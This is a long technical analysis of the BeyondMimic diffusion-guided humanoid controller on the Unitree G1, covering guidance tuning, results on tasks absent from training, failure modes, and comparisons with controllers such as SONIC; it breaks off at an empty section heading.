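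Frequent recalculation makes the robot respond faster to the joystick. If the computer starts calculating a new trajectory at every control step, the next calculation begins at most 40 milliseconds after the joystick moves and takes another 20 to finish. The robot then needs longer than that to change speed, because it can only accelerate properly while a foot is pushing against the floor.

In the first preprint, the model learns to predict actions for eight future steps, so the robot could in principle carry out all eight before the next calculation. It would then act without new information for 0.32 seconds, during which it could walk 32 centimetres. *UniPhys* reports the same trade-off in animation, where carrying out fewer actions per prediction makes a character more responsive but requires more computation.

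Frequent recalculation can also cause the indecision that affects separate planners, because each cycle starts from new noise. The robot's history makes this less likely. Once the robot has begun to pass a pillar on the left, it becomes more likely to continue left, and the cost of returning to the right rises. However, the history covers only 0.16 seconds, so it helps little while the robot is still walking straight towards the pillar.

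*Diffuse-CLoC* deals with this problem by keeping part of the previous trajectory, a method the RAI Institute compares to a conveyor belt. The next action is almost free of noise, later actions contain progressively more, and each cycle removes a little from all of them. When the robot uses the first action, the rest move forward and a new, fully noisy step joins the end. A decision to go left can therefore persist from one cycle to the next. The first preprint of BeyondMimic describes only the simpler procedure that starts from random noise.

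Keeping the previous trajectory also saves time by allowing fewer denoising steps. Ye and colleagues use only two per cycle. On the G1's built-in computer, this cut the time for a guided prediction from 92 milliseconds with ten steps to 22, before other improvements reduced it further. In simulated push tests, the robot stayed up for 58% of the test period with two steps, 61% with three and 45% with ten. Extra denoising steps therefore don't always improve control, but BeyondMimic doesn't carry over a trajectory that could make up for using fewer.

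### How hard to push

Engineers usually multiply the slope of the cost by a weight, called the guidance strength, before adding it to the model's own direction. This weight determines how much plausibility the system gives up for progress on the task. If it is too low, the robot walks naturally but doesn't follow the joystick. Too high a weight moves the predicted states away from the training data, so the network has to choose actions for a movement it wasn't trained on.

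A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose the forward speeds in the training data form a bell curve with an average of 0.6 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.2. The operator commands a speed of 1.0, using the joystick cost for a single speed. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(−weight × cost) gives another bell curve with the following average.

| Guidance weight | Average speed (m/s) |
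|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.98 |

The robot barely responds with a weight of 1. With a weight of 25, it makes up half the difference between its usual speed and the commanded one, reaching only one standard deviation above the average speed in the data. It never quite reaches the commanded speed, because the model always pulls it back towards its usual one.

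If the operator pushes the stick further to command 3.0 metres per second, the same weight of 25 raises the average to 1.8 metres per second, six standard deviations above the data's average. In a bell curve, only about one example in a billion would be that fast. The network has almost certainly never trained on one, so its estimate of how the legs should move at that speed is a guess. A weight that is safe for one command can therefore be too strong for another, and the best weight also depends on which movements the model has learned.

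This makes tuning harder than it looks from the short formulas. In the first preprint, Liao and colleagues do not give their guidance weights or report how performance changes with them. The cost functions need no training, but an engineer still has to find weights at which the robot responds and stays upright. The waypoint cost's pull grows with distance, so a weight that works at 1 metre may be too strong at 5. Limiting the total push is one way to reduce this problem.

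A system can also strengthen the push by exaggerating the target. When Ye and colleagues guided their simulated G1 to destinations, they let the commanded forward speed range from 0 to 5 metres per second in one version and from 0 to 8 in another. Both upper limits are far above the roughly 2 metres per second that the real robot can run. They make sense if the command mainly sets the strength of the push. In the bell-curve example with a weight of 1, a command of 8 metres per second produces an average speed of only 0.88. An operator then can't read the command as the speed the robot should reach.

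*NaP-Control* (2026), which proposes a different way of using diffusion models to control animated characters, criticises run-time guidance as slow, sometimes unstable and unable to adapt by practising the task. The speed objection mostly doesn't apply to BeyondMimic on the G1, at least with a laptop graphics chip, because the calculation takes 20 milliseconds. The other two objections are stronger. A policy trained by reinforcement learning for a particular task can fall thousands of times in simulation and learn which approach works. Guidance has to work with movements the model already knows, and a badly chosen cost or weight may only become apparent when the robot loses its balance.

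## Results on tasks absent from training

Liao and colleagues report in the abstract of the revised paper that guidance solved tasks "never encountered during training", including motion inpainting, joystick control and obstacle avoidance. They measured how well the model follows steering commands, mostly in simulation, but support the other tasks mainly with demonstrations.

| Task | Main measured result | Physical robot |
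|---|---|---|
| Joystick (first preprint) | Success in 80% of 50 runs | Demonstration |
| Velocity commands (revised paper) | Error of 12.14% walking and 13.65% running, in simulation | Demonstration of walking to running |
| Waypoints | None | Demonstration with external motion capture |
| Obstacle avoidance | None | Demonstration with external motion capture |
| Motion inpainting (revised paper) | None | Transfer reported in the abstract |

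### Steering with a joystick

In the first preprint's joystick test, apparently run in simulation, the robot completed all four three-second commands (forward, backward, turn left and turn right) in 40 of 50 runs. Liao and colleagues do not say how closely it had to follow the commands to succeed, or how many of the ten failures were falls.

The failures in the joystick runs probably came from the steering and not from a general lack of balance. Those runs lasted only 12 seconds, and the same model stayed upright in all 50 of the longer simulated walks with pushes.

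Whether 80% is good depends on how long the robot has to keep going. If all four commands were equally risky, the robot got through each one about 94.6% of the time. At that rate, it would have an 11% chance of getting through 40 commands, or two minutes with a new command every three seconds. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, since an operator would rarely switch straight from forward to backward. Still, a success rate measured over 12-second runs doesn't apply to hours of operation.

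For the revised paper, the team measured how much the simulated robot's velocity differed from the commanded velocity. If the errors are percentages of the commanded speed, as is usual, a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second was off by about 12 centimetres per second, and one told to run at 2 metres per second was off by about 27 centimetres per second.

Some of this error is unavoidable, because a body speeds up and slows down within every stride. When *SuperMimic* derives velocity commands from recordings, it averages the recorded velocity over 25 frames, which smooths out these changes. Guidance can also leave the robot consistently short of the commanded speed, because the model keeps pulling it back towards its usual speed. With a steady shortfall of 12%, a robot commanded to walk at 1 metre per second would be 1.2 metres behind after ten seconds. A person using a joystick would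 see this and push it further, but a program that estimated the robot's position from the commanded speed would get the position wrong.

The running result is more encouraging because the first preprint's model had learned only walking, and the revised model's percentage error was barely higher for running. However, average velocity error doesn't measure how often the robot fell, so it can't establish whether the revised model would have beaten 80% in the earlier test.

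*SuperMimic* trains a separate encoder specifically for this task. The encoder converts a velocity command and ten frames of recent observations into the latent that the controller uses. In the version trained by reinforcement learning, the simulated robot gets commands from a recording about half the time and random commands otherwise. The random commands range from 1.5 metres per second backward to 2 forward, and also include sideways movement and turning. The source of the commands can change every five seconds, and training lasts 100,000 iterations.

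This gives the controller a lot of practice at sudden changes that no performer made. BeyondMimic's merged model has no such practice, so its 80% is more impressive as a test of flexibility, but the model is less attractive as a finished joystick controller. Guidance has the advantage when the task requires a new kind of command. To control hand height as well as the robot's speed, an engineer using BeyondMimic can add a term to the cost function, whereas a controller trained for velocity commands would presumably need more training.

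Liao and colleagues also steered the physical G1 with a joystick, but in the first preprint they did not report how many attempts they made. They wrote that external motion capture improved the state estimates when they evaluated the merged model. The demonstration shows that guidance can run fast enough to steer a real robot, but not how well the G1 would follow the joystick outdoors with only its own sensors.

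### Reaching waypoints and avoiding obstacles

BeyondMimic demonstrated waypoint navigation and obstacle avoidance on the physical G1. An external motion-capture system located the robot, the waypoint and the obstacles, which a robot in an ordinary building would have to do itself. The software used these positions to calculate the costs. The G1 still had to generate suitable steps and keep its balance, but it didn't have to recognise a chair, estimate its distance or remember it after looking elsewhere.

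Accurate positions also make collisions easier to avoid. Suppose the planned path leaves 25 centimetres between the robot and a pillar. If the robot's estimate of its position drifts 20 centimetres in the wrong direction, the real gap shrinks to five centimetres, but the software still calculates 25. The same drift would make the robot stop 20 centimetres from the waypoint while the cost function indicated that it had arrived. A motion-capture system largely removes this error.

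The first preprint doesn't report a success rate for either task, how far from the waypoint the robot stopped, how many obstacle arrangements the team tried, or how often the robot touched something. Even if the robot succeeded ten times in a row, its true failure rate could still be about one in four.

The team released *Dataset* (2025) with the revised paper. It contains recordings of acrobatics, walking and running, plus 15 recordings that compare settings such as joint stiffness and observation history length. No recording has a label for joystick, waypoint, obstacle or inpainting trials, so other researchers can't use the labels to count successes and failures on those tasks.

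The demonstrations show that guided diffusion can keep a real, unstable robot upright, at least some of the time, while a cost function changes its predicted movements 25 times a second. An engineer would still need to know how often it fails before letting the robot walk through a room full of people.

### Filling in a motion

Motion inpainting, which appears only in the revised paper, shows why BeyondMimic generates states as well as actions. The RAI Institute points out that a policy that generates only actions cannot do inpainting.

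According to the abstract, guidance solved the task and the skills transferred to hardware. The main published figures contain no success rate for the task. An evaluation should measure at least whether the robot reaches the specified poses at the right times and whether it moves plausibly between them, since a robot could reach every pose on time but lunge and stumble in between.

Results from animation suggest that neither spatial guidance nor inpainting is certain to work. Karunratanakul and colleagues tried both with existing human-motion models and found them unsatisfactory. BeyondMimic may avoid the problem, since those models did not account for forces or balance, and the same researchers went on to develop a better method. But inpainting tasks vary widely in difficulty, so success on an easy one would be little evidence of success on a hard one.

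The difficulty of the inpainting tasks depends on where the poses came from and whether the recordings that contained them were in the training data. Suppose the operator takes two poses half a second apart from a recorded walk and deletes everything between them. A model that had memorized the recording could fill the gap perfectly. If the first pose comes from a walk and the second from a dance, the model has to generate a transition that performers may never have made.

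### Switching between skills

In the first preprint, Liao and colleagues described the merged model's skills as curves in the space of possible movements. The model can switch skills where two curves cross. A slow run and a fast walk have some similar postures and speeds, so a robot in one of those states could continue with either. Where the curves are far apart, guidance can't move the robot gradually from one skill to the other, and the model tends to stay in its current skill.

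The revised paper shows the physical G1 going from walking to running, an improvement on the earlier merged model, which couldn't run at all. Whether the model can make this transition without training examples of it is less clear. The LAFAN1 running recordings last several minutes, and the excerpts tested in the first preprint included sprints out and back, so the performers must have sped up, slowed down and turned around. If the merged model was trained on recordings like these, its training data probably included people breaking into a run.

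Walking to running is one of the easiest transitions. According to 商傳媒, the training data covers walking, running, dancing, martial arts, jumping and cartwheels. These six types allow 30 possible transitions, counting each direction separately, and some are much harder. To start a cartwheel from a run, for example, a robot has to plant the correct foot at a suitable speed, then lower its body and put its weight on one hand, all within a fraction of a second.

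Switching tasks may not require switching skills, so the abstract's phrase "seamless task switching" does not necessarily mean that the model can make all these changes. If an operator puts down the joystick and selects a waypoint, the software changes the cost function and the robot can keep walking as before. Changing from a walk to a cartwheel uses the same software but requires a completely different movement.

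*Dataset* also lists one recording as a combination of a side flip and a taekwondo skill. Each skill also has its own recording, and the combined file's name includes the word "merge", so an engineer may have joined the two reference motions before training a tracking policy. In that case, the policy learned a difficult transition from a reference that specified it, and the file would not be evidence that the merged model can choose such a transition while it runs.

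In BeyondMimic, the operator decides when the robot should do a somersault by choosing a cost function and when to apply it. Given that choice, the model computes the robot's next movements. The headline of 网易's *Science Robotics：机器人会空翻并不稀奇，伯克利、斯坦福团队搞定了“什么时候该空翻”* (2026), a Chinese news report, instead credits the team with working out when a robot should do a somersault.

### What was new about each task

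A task can be absent from training in four ways, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

A task can be absent from training because its objective is new. BeyondMimic's merged model never trained on the joystick cost, so following a joystick is a new task in this sense, even if the training data contains many examples of people walking forward and turning. Motion inpainting also belongs in this category until there is evidence that the poses required more than a new objective.

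The waypoint and obstacle demonstrations are the best examples of a new path, since the G1 walked routes that no performer had walked. The model represents future positions relative to where the robot is now, so a step in the middle of a room has the same representation as a step by the door. It also predicts only 0.64 seconds at a time. At 1 metre per second, a ten-metre route consists of about 16 such pieces, each of which could closely resemble one in the training data.

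A transition between known skills can count as a task absent from training. The demonstrated transition from walking to running probably does not, because the running recordings in the training data likely contain such a transition.

Finally, the movement itself can be absent from the training data. An example would be a robot trained only on walking and running that learned, through guidance alone, to crawl under a table. None of the reported demonstrations clearly shows this. The aerial cartwheels and spin-kicks are tracking results that the policies learned from reference motions, so they are not evidence of new abilities.

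| Result | What was new |
|---|---|
| Joystick and velocity commands | Objective |
| Motion inpainting | Objective |
| Waypoints | Path |
| Obstacle avoidance | Path |
| Walking to running | Transition, if the data didn't already contain it |

BeyondMimic does perform unseen tasks, but the new parts are mostly what the operator asked for and where the robot went. This is still useful because a delivery robot, for example, needs to reach thousands of different places, and almost all of them require only ordinary walking.

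### Joined in time or blended together

According to the revised paper's abstract, the model can also combine behaviours. A robot can either perform skills in sequence, such as walking to a table and then crouching, or blend them into one movement, such as walking while holding both hands above its head.

To perform one skill after another, the robot needs the end of the first to resemble the beginning of the second. If it can stop and stand between them, it can join almost any pair. Blending two skills, such as walking with the hands overhead, is harder because the robot is in an unfamiliar posture the whole time. In normal walking, the arms swing opposite the legs and reduce the body's twisting. Holding the hands overhead removes this effect and raises the robot's centre of mass. The body is balanced in recordings of normal walking and of standing with raised hands, but combining the legs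 from one with the arms from the other may not produce a balanced motion.

Joining skills smoothly is a research problem in its own right. *Seamless Human Motion Composition with Blended Positional Encodings* (Barquero, 2024) addresses how to generate a series of actions from text with realistic transitions between them. The paper names the lack of long, varied and labelled recordings as a main obstacle, since existing datasets often have sequences of up to ten seconds with a single instruction each. BeyondMimic has an advantage here because LAFAN1's recordings last for minutes and include real transitions, although only the ones its performers made.

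Robots can do a great deal without blending. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a G1 tidied a kitchen it had never seen. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chose from separate skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. When an action or transition failed, the model could choose a different next step. Three of BeyondMimic's developers, Truong, Tevet and Liu, also worked on *HomeBody*.

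That approach suits kitchen tasks, where the robot can usually stop and try again, much better than it suits a cartwheel, where a robot in midair can't wait for a new decision. BeyondMimic's single model could in principle make faster and smoother transitions, and its cost functions can act on several body parts at once, which separate skills can't easily do. The obstacle cost might already combine motions in small ways, for example when the robot pulls in an arm while walking past a shelf. The first preprint doesn't measure how often this happens or whether the data already contains similar movements.

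### How far guidance can go

Guidance only reweights the movements that the model has learned. It can make an uncommon movement common, but it must be extremely strong to produce a movement to which the model assigns almost no probability. This is the main reason to doubt that guidance can produce skills that are absent from the data.

The robot can perform an unseen task by joining familiar fragments of motion in a new order. With only three choices at each step (straight, left or right), there are about 3.5 billion different walks of 20 steps. No dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of these walks, even though they all consist of ordinary steps.

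Both arguments are right, but they apply in different cases. Suppose a robot has to turn left ten times in a row, and the model gives each left turn a probability of 0.1. Without guidance, the robot would make all ten turns about once in ten billion attempts. Now suppose guidance uses a cost function whose value is 7 lower for a left turn than for the alternatives. This raises the probability of each left turn to 99.2%, and the probability of all ten to about 92%.

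The same cost difference raises the probability of a single movement from one in a million to only about 0.1%. The cost difference would have to be about 14 to make that movement as likely as all the alternatives combined. Even this may not work in practice, because the network's estimates are unreliable so far from its training data.

In this example, the whole route was far less likely than the strange movement, but guidance produced it easily because the route could be divided into ten familiar choices. A new path through a room can be divided this way, but no arrangement of walking steps can produce an aerial cartwheel.

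Many useful tasks lie between these extremes. For example, stepping sideways while turning to look at something might combine familiar movements in a slightly unusual way. Whether guidance can produce this motion depends on how well the network interpolates between its training examples.

### Memory or recombination

A diffusion model trained to perfection would not fill those gaps at all. The reason lies in its training objective. For a noisy value y, the estimate that gives the lowest average error is a weighted average of the training examples:

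x̂ = Σ w_i · x_i

w_i ∝ exp(−(y − a · x_i)² / (2b²))

Here x_i is a training example, a is the factor by which the procedure multiplied the clean value, and b is the amount of noise it added. The weights w_i add up to 1, and the examples most likely to have produced y have the largest weights.

Suppose the training data contains only two walking speeds, 0.6 and 1.0 metres per second, equally often. Early in denoising, a might be 0.8 and b might be 0.6. For a noisy value of 0.68, the best estimate is 0.80, roughly halfway between the two examples. Near the end, b might be only 0.03 and a almost 1. For a noisy value of 0.85, the example of 1.0 gets practically all the weight, and the best estimate is 1.00. As the noise disappears, the result settles on one of the two recorded speeds, so the model would never generate a walking speed of 0.8.

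A real network doesn't reach this ideal. It uses the same limited set of parameters for every example, and its output changes fairly smoothly with its input. These imperfections allow it to generate a speed of 0.8 after training on 0.6 and 1.0, but they could also produce a posture halfway between two good ones that makes the robot fall. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much a particular model remembers and how much it recombines.

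BeyondMimic's demonstrations don't show whether it can invent movements, because a system that only replayed memorized ones could also follow a new path. Video games have long used a technique called motion matching, in which software repeatedly searches a library for the recorded fragment that best fits a character's current pose and desired direction. The character can go anywhere, even though every fragment comes from the library. BeyondMimic generates a new trajectory every 40 milliseconds and uses only its beginning, so it could in principle join remembered fragments in much the same way.

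Both explanations could also account for the simulated robot's success under random pushes. Liao and colleagues disturbed the tracking policies while collecting data, so the merged model was trained on many examples of recovery that it could have memorized. The velocity errors might be more informative if the commanded speeds fell between the speeds in the data. But the data included recordings of many people walking and running, so there may have been few gaps between the recorded speeds.

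There is some evidence that a related humanoid controller, MaskedMimic, can recombine what it has learned. NVIDIA reports that it could interact with objects on uneven ground, although its training had included object interaction only on flat, undisturbed ground. MaskedMimic had to use both abilities at the same time, so this is closer to blending skills than to joining them. The result comes from simulation, and MaskedMimic, unlike BeyondMimic, trains on partially specified goals. It makes recombination plausible for BeyondMimic but doesn't demonstrate it there.

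### Experiments that could decide

A useful test would measure how far the robot's movements are from the training data. Researchers could cut a successful waypoint run into 0.64-second pieces, describe each one relative to the robot's starting position, and search for the most similar piece in the training data. They would need to search the disturbed simulation runs as well as the original recordings, since the merged model learned from those runs.

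The distances between the guided movements and their nearest matches in the training data would need a baseline. No two human steps are identical, so a piece of movement could be five centimetres from its nearest match without containing anything new. The researchers could record a fresh walk, have the robot track it, and measure how far the result is from the training data. Memory or slight variation could explain the guided movements if they were no further away than the fresh walk. If they were much further away and the robot still stayed upright, the model would have produced something new.

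Repeating the search separately for different parts of the body would show whether the robot had joined two skills or blended them. If the legs closely matched a walking recording and the arms a waving one, but no recording matched the whole body, the robot would have blended the skills. If it had joined them, the whole body would match one recording before the switch and another after it.

Another experiment could remove every change from walking to running from the training data, while keeping plenty of steady walking and steady running. Researchers would train one model on the complete data and another on the edited data, then have each speed up from a walk to a run 50 times. If both did equally well, the transition couldn't depend on remembered examples. If the second model stayed in a walk or fell, the demonstration on the physical robot would probably have depended more on the data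 than on composition.

This experiment would be more convincing than the distance test because it changes what the model could have memorized from its training data, but it would be harder to do properly. A tracking policy that stumbles during a walk may take several quick steps to recover, and the model could learn from those steps most of what it needs to start running. The researchers would have to remove these accidental examples too, and replace what they removed with an equal amount of ordinary walking and running, so that the second model didn't do worse just because it had less training data.

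Researchers could use the same method to test how far this ability extends. They could first remove a narrow range of walking speeds from the training data, then transitions between similar skills, then transitions between dissimilar ones, such as from running to a cartwheel. The success rates would show how performance changes as tasks become less similar to the nearest training example.

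## How the system fails and what the failures look like

In the revised paper, Liao and colleagues list five weaknesses. When the robot misjudges its own state, the mistake carries over into the movement the model generates. The model doesn't look far enough ahead to plan a long route. The robot is also prone to stumbling as a motion begins or finishes. Cost functions steer it well towards rough goals but less well towards precise ones, and sometimes it keeps repeating a single movement. The first preprint had already described drifting state estimates and the difficulty of leaving a skill. It calls the drift failures "occasional" and gives no rate.

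Outside counts of failures are rare and cover only the tracking stage. *MimicX* (2026), a paper on learning movements from video, tested mjlab's version of the BeyondMimic tracker on 12 motions. The tracker completed 10 (83%), while MimicX's own method completed 11. The additional motion seems to have been a broad jump. SONIC, another tracker, completed 60 of 72 runs in the same tests, also 83%, so failing about one time in six was not unusual for a good tracker.

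### Drift in state estimation

A G1 has no sensor that directly measures its speed over the ground. It can estimate its speed by adding up accelerometer readings, but the errors in those readings accumulate. After ten seconds, a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared makes the estimated speed wrong by 0.5 metres per second and the estimated position wrong by 2.5 metres.

Legged robots usually correct this by using a planted foot as a reference. The foot is stationary, so if the joint sensors show it moving backward relative to the pelvis at 0.8 metres per second, the pelvis must be moving forward at that speed. In the first preprint, the estimator includes a Kalman filter, which combines several sources of information and gives less weight to the less reliable ones.

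The correction introduces errors when the robot is not standing on its feet. Suppose a G1 is getting up, with its weight on its hands and hip, and one foot slides across the floor at 0.3 metres per second. An estimator that treats the foot as planted will calculate that the body is moving at that speed in the opposite direction. After two seconds, the estimated position is 60 centimetres off. Liao and colleagues saw such failures when the robot was getting up under the tracking policy, and also in some of the merged model's recoveries. Drift is particularly harmful during recoveries, because the robot most needs accurate estimates when it is about to fall.

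The merged model continues the motion described by the last few states, so the error affects the movement itself. If those states wrongly show the body moving backward, the model generates the steps that usually follow a backward movement. The robot then steps to correct a fall that isn't happening, which can unbalance it. A fixed error in position does less damage because the first preprint's model describes positions relative to the robot's current position, so the error cancels out. The error still shifts the robot relative to waypoints and obstacles.

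For the tracking policies, the team used a lidar or removed the inputs that depend on the estimate. Removing them is harder in the merged model because its cost functions need predicted positions and velocities. The team tested that model with external motion capture. The sensor-only input that Carroll and colleagues use would be more portable. Liao and colleagues left developing an estimator that works across such varied motions to future work.

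### Looking only 0.64 seconds ahead

In 0.64 seconds, a G1 covers 64 centimetres at a walk of 1 metre per second, or 1.28 metres at a run of 2.

Planning 0.64 seconds ahead is enough to get the robot past a pillar but not out of a dead end. If the robot is at the back of an alcove 1.5 metres deep and its waypoint is behind the back wall, it must first walk away from the waypoint for 1.5 seconds. Every 0.64-second trajectory that starts to leave ends farther from the waypoint than the robot is now, so it scores worse than staying put. The robot stops or paces at the wall, even though it has learned every motion it needs to get out.

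A longer horizon would help with some of these cases. *DiPLO* (2026), a system for robots that handle objects while moving, compares five motion generators with horizons from 0.4 to 2.0 seconds. Tracking errors did not grow with the horizon and were lowest at 1.28 and 2.0 seconds. But the generators with longer horizons also executed longer segments before replanning, so replanning fell from 4.2 times a second to about once every two seconds.

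DiPLO can plan so rarely because a separate tracker keeps the robot balanced between plans. BeyondMimic's merged model has to balance the robot itself, so it would need to predict further ahead and still recalculate as often as it does now, which takes more computation.

Even a 2-second horizon would be too short for the alcove. If the robot has to travel 1 metre sideways to get round the wall, it takes about 4 seconds just to draw level with its starting point. A conventional route planner could solve this by placing waypoints around the wall. It would choose only positions on the floor and leave the body's movement to the merged model, so it would be much less likely to produce a physically impossible plan than a planner that generates whole-body motion.

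### Stumbling at the start and end

The stumbles probably have more than one cause. In training, the simulator can start a tracking policy mid-stride at the recorded speed, but a real robot has to start from rest. If the recording begins with the performer already walking, the first commands require momentum the robot doesn't have.

The merged model also has less training data for the ends of motions. In the first preprint's format, each training example needs four past steps and 16 future ones. Unless engineers pad the data, the last 0.64 seconds of each simulated run can serve only as future steps to predict, not as a point to predict from. The model could therefore learn to bring the robot almost to the end of a motion without learning what to do next.

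If these explanations are right, engineers could add a second or two of standing to both ends of every recording, with a smooth transition into the motion. They could also collect extra simulated runs that start from rest.

Standard success rates can easily miss this weakness. In the first preprint's walking test, a run counted as a fall only when the robot's head dropped below 0.2 metres. A G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, so it could trip and land on its hands and knees without the run counting as a fall. The model's 100% success rate in that test therefore rules out complete collapses but not stumbles.

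### Coarse aims and fine ones

Thousands of the movements the model could generate would satisfy "walk to the table", but very few would put a fingertip on a particular switch. Suppose the hand's position half a second from now has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres along each axis across the model's plausible movements. Even if the switch is at the average position, only about 8% of those movements put the hand within a centimetre of it along one axis, and about one in 2,000 do so along all three.

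Guidance can make those movements more common, but it has to be much stronger when the tolerance is smaller. If the switch is 10 centimetres to one side of the hand's usual position, a guidance weight of 100 leaves the hand 5 centimetres short on average. A weight of 900 reduces the average shortfall to 1 centimetre, but individual attempts would still vary by about 3 centimetres. Such a high weight also acts on every error in the half-finished trajectory and can push the robot into postures for which the network has no good commands.

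Another problem with specifying a single hand position is that models tend to ignore sparse spatial goals, as Karunratanakul and colleagues found in animation. Guiding the hand over several steps helps, but it doesn't make the robot follow the predicted path more accurately. If the hand ends up 2 centimetres from where the model predicted, changing the weight on the prediction won't remove that error.

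Some fine-grained goals can't be written as a cost function. In the first preprint, the state contains the position and velocity of each body part, but the orientation of only the base. An engineer can therefore specify the hand's height but has no direct way to specify that the palm should face up. Adding the missing orientations to the state would make such goals possible, but would require training a new model.

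### Stuck in one movement

Liao and colleagues describe each skill as a curve in the space of possible movements. Guidance is supposed to move the robot onto the curve that suits the task, but when that curve is too far away, they write, the model "often becomes trapped in its current mode".

A simplified calculation shows why distance matters. Suppose one number describes the movement, and the training data forms two equal bell curves, one for each skill, each with a standard deviation of 1. As guidance pushes the movement away from the current skill, the model pulls it back because movements between the two skills are rare in the data.

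| Distance between the skills | Strongest pull back to the current skill |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.4 |

A steady push of 1.5 carries the movement from one skill to another when the two are 4 apart. When they are 6 apart, the same push shifts the movement only 1.5 from its usual form, where the push balances the pull back toward the old skill. The operator would see the old skill continue, slightly distorted, such as a walk with an odd lean.

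The calculation ignores the fact that noise blurs the skills together early in denoising, so a cost function can still steer the model toward one of them fairly easily. It also ignores a constraint: the robot's recent history fixes its starting point, and the new skill has to be reachable from there within 0.64 seconds. A robot in mid-stride with its weight on the wrong foot may be unable to get into a cartwheel in that time, however strong the guidance.

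Short memory may explain why the model sometimes repeats a movement even when nothing is pushing it elsewhere. In the first preprint, the history covers about 0.16 seconds. If a performer always hops three times and then stops, the last 0.16 seconds look much the same after each hop, so the model can't count the hops. At best, it learns to stop after a hop one time in three, and about one run in 60 would continue past ten hops. If the network underestimates the chance of stopping, the hopping could go on far longer. A longer history or an explicit counter would help, but neither would give the model a way to move between distant skills.

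### How far the latents helped

The first preprint attributes the trapping to "current action based diffusion models", and the revised model generates latents instead of actions. This might bring the curves closer together, since a latent between two skills is more likely to decode to a usable command. But the robot's physical states are as far apart as before. A running robot still has to slow down, place its feet and lower its hands before it can do a cartwheel.

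The latents raised the success rate for simulated cartwheels from 5% to 95%, and the revised model also switched from walking to running on the physical robot. But BeyondMimic still lists getting stuck as a failure, so the abstract's phrase "seamless task switching" can't be taken entirely literally.

Engineers can add recordings of the missing transitions, or make the robot pass through a posture that many skills share, such as standing. Returning to standing is simple, but it rules out transitions that depend on speed, such as a run-up into a cartwheel.

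### When the robot has fallen or someone is holding it

The training data may not cover a robot lying on the floor or hanging from a gantry (a frame that catches it during tests). Liao and colleagues noticed that the merged model then keeps the robot largely still, so an operator can lift it back into a posture that the data covers. They contrast this with policies trained by reinforcement learning, which often make the robot move erratically in such situations.

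The BeyondMimic paper does not explain the difference, but the models' inputs are a plausible reason. The tracking policies follow a recording that keeps playing after the robot falls, so they still receive targets for the next kick while the robot is on the floor. The merged model does not follow a recording. It continues the recent motion, and when the robot has hardly moved for the last 0.16 seconds, staying still is a likely continuation.

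Staying still after a fall matters because people have to approach the robot, and a thrashing arm or leg can injure them. Stillness also gives them time to reach the power switch. But the first preprint doesn't report the number of trials, measure how much the robot moved or test the policy side by side with another. Its model was also trained only on walking. The revised model was trained on running and cartwheels, so it could respond more violently to an unfamiliar posture.

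Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce thrashing. *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* (Lindahl, 2025) describes robots controlled by BFM-Zero, which learns through reinforcement learning. When someone pushes them, they run a few steps, regain their balance and return to standing. A push is a milder test than a fall, but the example suggests that the range of situations in training matters as well as the type of model.

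A robot that stays still can be dangerous because its motors remain powered, and it may start walking again as soon as somebody lifts it into a familiar posture. An active joystick or waypoint cost also keeps pushing a trapped robot to move, so the robot may move less in a test without guidance than it would in use. Staying still after a crash also doesn't protect bystanders who were in the robot's path before it crashed. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Unitree H1 veered off course at high speed and crashed during preparations in Beijing. That incident has no known connection to BeyondMimic, but a G1 that can sprint needs a clear area around it and an independent way to stop it.

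### Checks for a tester

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The robot steps to correct a movement that isn't happening | Drift in the velocity estimate | Compare the estimate with motion capture, or add lidar |
| It stops or paces at a wall | Short horizon | Place waypoints along a route around the wall |
| It stumbles in the first or last second | Abrupt recordings or too few examples | Add standing to both ends, and count stumbles as well as falls |
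| It gets close to a target but misses | Guidance too weak for a fine aim | Guide several steps, and raise the weight gradually |
| It keeps its old movement after the task changes | No nearby route between the skills | Pass through standing, or record the transition |
| It lies still after a fall | Unfamiliar posture | Switch off the motors before lifting it |

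## Other ways to build one controller for many tasks

BeyondMimic receives a task as a cost function, which is one reason it has trouble with precise goals and distant skills. Other controllers receive tasks in different forms, such as a complete motion to follow, a few poses with deadlines, or a code that represents a learned skill. The form determines what the controller must learn in training and how much work each new task takes afterwards.

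### A complete reference motion

The most direct approach is to train one tracking policy on so much human motion that it can follow almost any reference. A new task then requires only a new reference. At NVIDIA, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *SONIC* with 611 hours of motion, about 250 times as much as LAFAN1 contains. They based their simulation settings on BeyondMimic's and trained on 128 GPUs for seven days, or about 21,500 GPU-hours.

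SONIC accepts reference motions in several formats. For example, an operator's headset and trackers supply human body positions, while a planner supplies joint angles for the robot. A separate encoder converts each format into the same kind of compact code, and one decoder turns that code and the last ten sensor readings into motor commands. Training penalises the encoders when they give the same motion different codes in different formats, so the decoder needs no information about where a motion came from.

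To follow joystick commands, SONIC needs a planner. This second network generates 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement between the robot's current pose and a target pose derived from the command. Planning takes about 12 milliseconds on the kind of small computer robots carry, and the planner can run again every 100 milliseconds or as soon as the command changes.

Luo and colleagues reduced the gap between the motions a planner produces and those a controller can carry out. They trained the planner and controller on the same recordings, disturbed the reference motions during training, and filtered out unrealistic commands. In simulation, with commanded speeds of up to 5 metres per second, the robot stayed upright in 197 of 200 tests, compared with 86 for OpenHomie, a controller built specifically for locomotion.

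On the physical G1, SONIC attempted 124 motions once each and completed 123. Its true failure rate could still be about 4%, but no other general tracker discussed here has been tested on so many different motions on hardware. The average position error was 25.7 millimetres, compared with 22.3 in simulation. The error was larger at the feet, at 53.7 millimetres compared with 29.0 in simulation, which matters when a robot has to step on something small.

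SONIC's main weakness is that something else must plan the whole movement. If a planner doesn't account for a shelf, its reference motion can pass through the shelf, and SONIC will try to follow it. SONIC also has trouble with very dynamic motions. *SuperMimic* found that the released version of SONIC failed in simulation on all 44 flips and all 22 side rolls, which together made up more than a third of its failures.

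### A few poses with deadlines

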